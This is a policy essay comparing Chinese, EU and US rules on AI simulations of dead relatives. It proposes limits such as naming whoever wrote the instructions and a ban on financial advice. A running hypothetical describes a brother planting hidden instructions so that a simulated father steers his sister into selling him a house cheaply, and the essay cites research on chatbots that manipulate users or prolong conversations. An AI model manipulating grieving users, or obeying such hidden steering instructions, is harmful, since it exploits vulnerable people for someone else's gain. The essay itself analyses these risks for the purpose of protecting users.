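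The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of December 2025 would have forbidden companies to simulate an older user's relatives. The final text, as it appears in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, has no such ban. It requires providers to guide older users towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond when these users ask for help. For minors, the final text is stricter than the draft, which would have allowed virtual relatives and partners with a guardian's consent. Companies may no longer offer these to minors even with consent, so a Chinese company couldn't offer Robo-Dad to a boy of Jayce Gowin's age.

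Some of the articles also protect adults. Article 19 requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to keep the user there by continuing the conversation. That would outlaw the promise of "one more thing" that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Article 8 forbids providers to lead users into unreasonable decisions through psychological manipulation or similar means, if this harms the users' lawful interests. Helen would have trouble relying on Article 8, because selling to a brother at a quarter below the market price isn't plainly unreasonable, and because the Measures bind the provider, but it was Martin who wrote the line.

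Article 13 comes closer to Helen's situation. If a provider discovers that a user is suffering a major loss of property, it must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and Martin could easily be Helen's emergency contact.

The fines are small. The maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if the violation harms somebody's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins. Both are well below the roughly $100,000 that Martin gained. But the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would probably deter it more.

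The Measures also require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Most mourners already know this, but City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes an elderly woman who doesn't, and for whom the news would be devastating. She talks by tablet to a simulation of her son Dongzi and asks him to remember to call, unaware that he died in a car accident a year earlier. The report appeared in April, before the Measures took effect. A provider that obeys them now has to tell such a woman that the face on the screen is artificial, and she will presumably ask why. She is also more exposed to influence than Helen, because she has no reason to doubt that the advice is her son's.

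None of this addresses whether the dead person agreed. China's Supreme People's Court covered the dead person's interests in guidelines it issued on September 7, 2026. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that relatives can seek damages when an unauthorized digital likeness harms a dead person's name, image or reputation. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the guidelines create no new law but carry real authority with judges. Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce infringing content may be liable, and so may a provider that ignores a proper complaint.

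This protects the donor only if a relative sues, and the relative who made the simulation won't. It also requires damage to the donor's reputation. Even if Helen's father had refused in writing to be simulated, a claim based on his reputation would be difficult if the simulation was charming and harmed nobody's opinion of him.

#### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban applies if all of these are true:

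1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the AI Act's ban on manipulation without meaning to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques because human feedback rewarded them. A simulated father that learned to tell people what they want to hear is a similar case. However, the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It also accepts that a chatbot labeled as an AI can still break the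 ban in some cases, which matters here because nearly every user of a simulated relative already knows it is an AI.

Under the AI Act, companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, and the Commission counts an activity as professional when it regularly brings economic benefit. Martin bought only one house, so he would be exempt unless his scheme amounted to criminal fraud, since the Commission says crime is never purely personal.

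A second ban in Article 5 covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list grief. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, make a similar criticism of China's Measures, which they think define vulnerable groups too simply. They would add a person's mental state to the definition. That would cover a newly widowed man of 50, though someone would have to assess his mental state.

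The Act's disclosure duty, in Article 50, has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI companions and avatars among their examples. Providers must also take account of users whose age or disability makes them vulnerable. People who use an AI system professionally ("deployers") must label the deepfakes they make, but a private person who makes a deepfake of someone in their own household needn't.

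Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on generated content. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The mark records that an AI produced the words, but an AI produced both the true story about the shelves and the invented one about the turkey, so the mark doesn't help Helen tell them apart.

#### The United States

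New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. In New York, a companion must tell users that it isn't human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires this notice only where a reasonable person could be misled, but it also requires break reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both laws require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, but neither, as enacted, limits what a simulation may tell an adult to do with her house.

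Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these two laws with China's draft. Xin sees the American laws as procedural, because they let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's rules assume that users are vulnerable and that the government should protect their relationships with other people. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes that American state legislatures have passed laws similar to China's on disclosure and user safety.

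Other state laws deal with digital replicas of the dead. California's lets an estate sue over an unauthorized replica in a film or recording for 70 years after the death, but only if the person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value. It would probably not cover Helen's father, who was not famous. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everybody's voice and likeness and passes the right to the heirs, though it mainly covers commercial and public uses. Neither law was written for private conversations like Helen's. Because the right belongs to the heirs, they can license a simulation that the dead person would have hated, unless that person restricted it in advance.

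#### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to the personal data of the dead. It lets member states make their own rules, and some have. In France, people can leave instructions about what happens to their data after they die. China's personal information law gives close relatives the right to see, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise.

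Living people keep their rights over their personal data. Helen's father's messages contain a lot about her, and what she types to the simulation is her own data, so a European company needs a lawful reason to use either. This could stop a provider from selling advertisers what she confides to the simulation, but it wouldn't prevent the simulation from giving her bad advice.

| Rules | Do they protect the donor? | Do they protect the user? |
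|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | No | Yes, against the provider's manipulation and obstruction; minors may not have virtual relatives |
| China's court guidelines | Partly, if a relative sues | Only incidentally |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes against companies; a relative acting privately is mostly exempt |
| New York and California companion laws | No | A little, through notices and suicide precautions |
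| US laws on digital replicas | Mostly the famous, through their heirs | No |
| EU data protection law | No, except where a member state adds rules | Their data, but not their decisions |

### How well the proposed limits would work

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend consent from both the donor and the user, adults-only access, clear information about the risks, and sensitive procedures for retiring a simulation. The table also includes limits based on the problems with advertising, invented memories and hidden instructions. Nobody has tested any of these measures on people who use simulated relatives, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

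| Limit | Premise it addresses | Evidence that it would work | Cost to users who benefit | Way around it on a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's consent | None directly | None; a donor can consent and still secretly steer the user | Excludes most people who have already died | The user says she has permission |
| User's consent | Controller's interests | Untested | One question at the start | A relative sets it up and answers for her |
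| Adults only | Grief; difficulty of checking | Untested | Bereaved children lose a comfort | A child uses a parent's account |
| No advertising or purchases in the relative's voice | Controller's interests | Good reason to expect it, since it removes a motive | Free versions may disappear | The provider's usual advertising runs because nothing identifies the chat as a simulation |
| No advice on money, wills, medicine or votes | Borrowed standing | Plausible but untested | Loses useful nagging and help with decisions | The user asks for "a story" in which Dad gives advice |
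| Third-person speech | Borrowed standing | Weak; users treated the narrator as the relative | Less closeness | One line of instructions restores "I" |
| Marking of invented content | Difficulty of checking | Mixed; warnings about deepfakes helped only partly | Interrupts the conversation | The chatbot has no records to compare |
| Named controller | Controller's interests | Untested, but gives Helen the fact she lacked | Almost none | Martin types the instructions in Helen's account |
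| Session limits | Grief | Weak; persuasion takes minutes | Cuts people off on bad nights | A new chat, or another app |
| Dignified ending | Grief | Untested | Small | The user has only a "delete" button |
| Independent advice before large transfers | All four, at the moment of decision | Moderate; courts value it, but people can ignore it | A fee and a delay | None needed; she simply doesn't mention the simulation |

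#### Consent and age

Donor consent is worth requiring for the donor's sake, but it does little to limit the influence, because a donor like Ruth can consent to everything and still secretly steer her son. Requiring the user's consent would limit it more, if that consent covers any private instructions as well as the conversation.

An age limit is easy to justify for a child who, like Sam in the design fiction, is too young to be sure what death is. But it could also exclude children whom the simulations might help. Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain, told City News Service that he had seen children recover from depression after talking to recreated parents. This is weak evidence because he sells the product, but a bereaved 16-year-old may miss a mother more than most adults do.

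Enforcement can push users to other apps. On the day China's Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features of their general chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that several other apps then saw an influx of these users and began asking for identification. These checks may well keep out some children, but they don't stop a child whose parent logs in and hands over the phone.

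#### Changing what the simulation says

Having the simulation refer to the dead person in the third person is the easiest of these limits to implement and perhaps the least useful, since people in the Colorado study confided in the narrator anyway. It might still help with a decision about money, because a relative who hears "He would have wanted Martin to have it" has more reason to ask "How do you know?" than one who hears "I want Martin to have it."

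To mark invented content, the software would have to compare each statement about the dead person with the donor's records. It could then add a small note to its reply, such as "from his letter of May 1998" or "a guess". In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, warnings reduced the influence of a deepfake without removing it, and notes like these would probably do the same for a false statement.

But Martin's line about their father's wish is in the simulation's instructions. Software that checked replies against everything it had been given could mark the wish as supported by the record, which would make Helen trust it more. So the note needs to give the information's source, which for this line would be "Martin typed this in March."

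A ban on advice would limit what a simulation says without changing its voice. The ban should not cover all talk of medicine, because a simulated mother who asks "Have you taken your tablets, pet?" is doing some good. A better rule would let her remind her son of what his doctor prescribed, but not recommend starting or stopping a treatment. On politics, she could tell him that she voted Labour all her life, if she did, but not how she would vote next spring.

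#### Naming whoever wrote the instructions

A notice at the top of Helen's screen might read, "Martin wrote these instructions and last changed them on March 4. Read them here." The notice would discourage dishonest instructions without burdening honest users, because Martin would know that his sister could read whatever he wrote.

Under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A simulated father who only chats is probably not such an agent. But if he starts helping Martin buy a house, the reason for disclosure applies to him too.

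The experiments in which labels failed are weak evidence against this proposal, because those labels only identified a message as coming from an AI. Under the proposal, Helen would learn that the buyer wrote the advice, which would give her a reason to discount it.

The notice would also have to include the provider's instructions. If a company instructs its simulations to encourage users to come back tomorrow, users should be able to read that instruction. A notice would not reveal habits that a model acquired in training, so somebody also has to test the simulation's replies.

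#### Time limits and endings

China's Measures require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI models typically took about 14 minutes to change people's opinions, so eight such conversations would fit before the first reminder. The reminder may help someone who is neglecting sleep or friends, but it offers little protection against a simulation's advice.

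How a simulation ends matters because a user who fears losing it has a reason to do what it says. When ByteDance closed Doubao's companion feature, it gave users three months to move their data to a sister app before permanent deletion on October 15, 2026, while Alibaba closed Qianwen's immediately. The Measures require advance notice where possible and an easy exit, and they let users copy their chat history.

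A good procedure for simulated relatives would go a little further by letting the user choose the end date, save what she wanted, and have a last conversation in which the simulation did not plead. Afterwards, the company would not write to her in the relative's name. Henry's children, in the third design fiction, would also have needed the right to end a simulation that somebody else had paid for.

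#### Advice from somebody outside the conversation

A rule could require the lawyer who handles a sale between relatives to ask the seller: "Has anyone told you what your father would have wanted, including a chatbot?" If a chatbot has, the lawyer would then ask who set it up and whether the seller has read its instructions. This rule doesn't require technology companies to cooperate, and it works equally well when the simulation runs on a general chatbot.

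A consultation costing, say, $500 is a modest expense in a house sale, and it would pay for itself if it prevented one $100,000 loss in every 200 sales. The same fee would be absurd for a $1,000 gift, so the requirement needs a threshold, but a controller can stay below it by asking for small sums often. Miss Allcard's case is a reminder that some people reject good advice. Helen could also forget to mention the simulation to the adviser, or be too embarrassed to.

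### A draft ban on promotion and financial advice

The obvious rule would be "A simulated relative must not promote products or give financial advice." It is too vague to use. "Don't waste good butter, pet" is arguably financial advice, and a grandmother who recommends her own apple cake is promoting something. A more usable version might read:

1. While a chatbot speaks as a dead person, or reports what that person would think, it must not
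   - mention a product, business, cause or candidate that anyone has paid to have mentioned;
   - ask questions in order to collect information for advertisers;
   - recommend for or against a particular sale, loan, gift, investment, insurance policy or change to a will, or attribute to the dead person a wish about one.
2. Advice on everyday shopping is allowed if nobody has paid for it.
3. The chatbot may quote the dead person's real words on any subject if it identifies the letter or recording and gives the date. Paid mentions remain forbidden.
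4. If a user asks for advice that the rule forbids, the chatbot must stop speaking as the relative. It may then help under its own name, without guessing at the relative's opinion.
5. Nobody may instruct a simulation to break these rules. Providers must design and test their systems to follow them.

#### The house

Helen asks whether she should sell to Martin for $300,000. Under the rule, the chatbot has to stop speaking as her father. It might reply, "I can't tell you what your father would have wanted. Speaking as the assistant, I suggest getting an independent valuation before you agree a price." Martin's instruction breaks the fifth clause whether or not he made up their father's wish. If their father did write in a letter that he wanted Martin to have the house, the simulation can show Helen the letter, and she can check the handwriting.

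The rule does less against Martin's slower method. It forbids "I told you that day I'd hate to see strangers in here" because that line attributes to the father a wish about who gets the house. But it allows the simulation to say that Martin went up the ladder every autumn, or that his father pictured him carving the turkey, because these remarks don't mention a sale. A ban broad enough to stop them would also stop a simulated father from saying anything nice about his son. To guard against these remarks, Helen needs to know that Martin wrote the instructions and that he wants the house.

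Even the direct advice would sometimes get past the provider's filter. Suppose the filter blocks 95% of forbidden replies, and Helen's questions prompt one such reply on each of ten evenings. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden reply reaches her is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She may well remember that reply and forget the refusals.

#### The recipe

Bianca is making carbonara and asks the simulation of her grandmother Laura how many eggs to use. The simulation answers, "Three yolks and one whole egg, and don't you dare put cream in it." The rule allows this answer. It also allows "Buy the good eggs, it's worth it", because that is everyday shopping.

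The simulation could also name a brand. If Laura wrote the brand on her recipe card, the simulation may quote the card. If the model made up the detail by picking a common brand, the reply is inaccurate but lawful. If the egg company paid for the mention, the same words are forbidden, even if Laura bought those eggs for 40 years. The delivery advertisement in the original story clearly breaks this rule. Bianca can't tell these cases apart by reading the reply, but a regulator can, because payments leave contracts and invoices.

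If the company can no longer advertise in Laura's voice, it may withdraw its free version, which would be a loss for Bianca. But it could still show an ordinary banner ad beside the conversation, as long as the simulation of Laura doesn't recommend the product.

#### On a general chatbot

A provider can apply the rule only if its system recognizes a simulated relative. The instruction "Reply as my late father" is easy to recognize, but "You are Frank, a retired electrician with two children" could also describe a character in a novel. Applying the rule to every character would annoy many writers in order to protect a few mourners. If the provider didn't apply it to every character, Martin could avoid the rule by leaving out the word "late".

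The conversation often reveals that the simulated person is dead, since Helen will eventually mention the funeral. The system could apply the rule from then on. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can avoid the rule entirely. It would therefore work best on companies that openly sell simulated relatives, fairly well on the large general chatbots, and hardly at all on a brother with the technical skill to run his own model.

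### Should the law restrict private mourning?

A liberal will dislike much of this, largely regardless of whether mourners are fragile, because talking to one's dead father is close to praying or writing a diary, and the state doesn't inspect prayers for financial content. Judge Kent allowed Mary Green to take advice from what she believed was her husband's spirit, so it would be odd to forbid Helen to ask software for it. To enforce the rule, a company would also have to examine intimate conversations for forbidden subjects. If Helen wrote the instructions herself, the law would be restricting her from thinking aloud.

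The objection is strong, but most of the draft doesn't restrict how Helen mourns. The bans on paid mentions and on collecting information for advertisers restrict companies, and the ban on contrary instructions mostly restricts people like Martin. A person's freedom to pray doesn't entitle an insurance company to write the reply. When somebody else has written part of the reply for their own benefit, the conversation is no longer private in the sense the liberal wants to defend.

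The ban on financial advice is different because it also applies when Helen is on her own, and there the objection seems right. Someone who has written a simulation's instructions, and whom nobody is paying or secretly steering, should be able to turn that part of the rule off. A widow who thinks best by asking her simulated husband about the insurance could then keep doing so. Martin might exploit this exception by offering to "help" his sister with the settings, and Helen would still have a model that tends to agree with her. But she would be relying on her own description of her father, and adults are allowed to make decisions in stranger ways.

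Privacy is a good reason to prefer rules about design to rules that require monitoring users. China's Article 13, which requires providers to watch for a user's financial losses and contact someone, is more intrusive than anything in the draft. A regulator can check a design without reading anyone's conversations. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps with a simulated user, and an inspector could test a simulated relative the same way, using an invented father, an invented house and an invented brother who wants to buy it cheaply.
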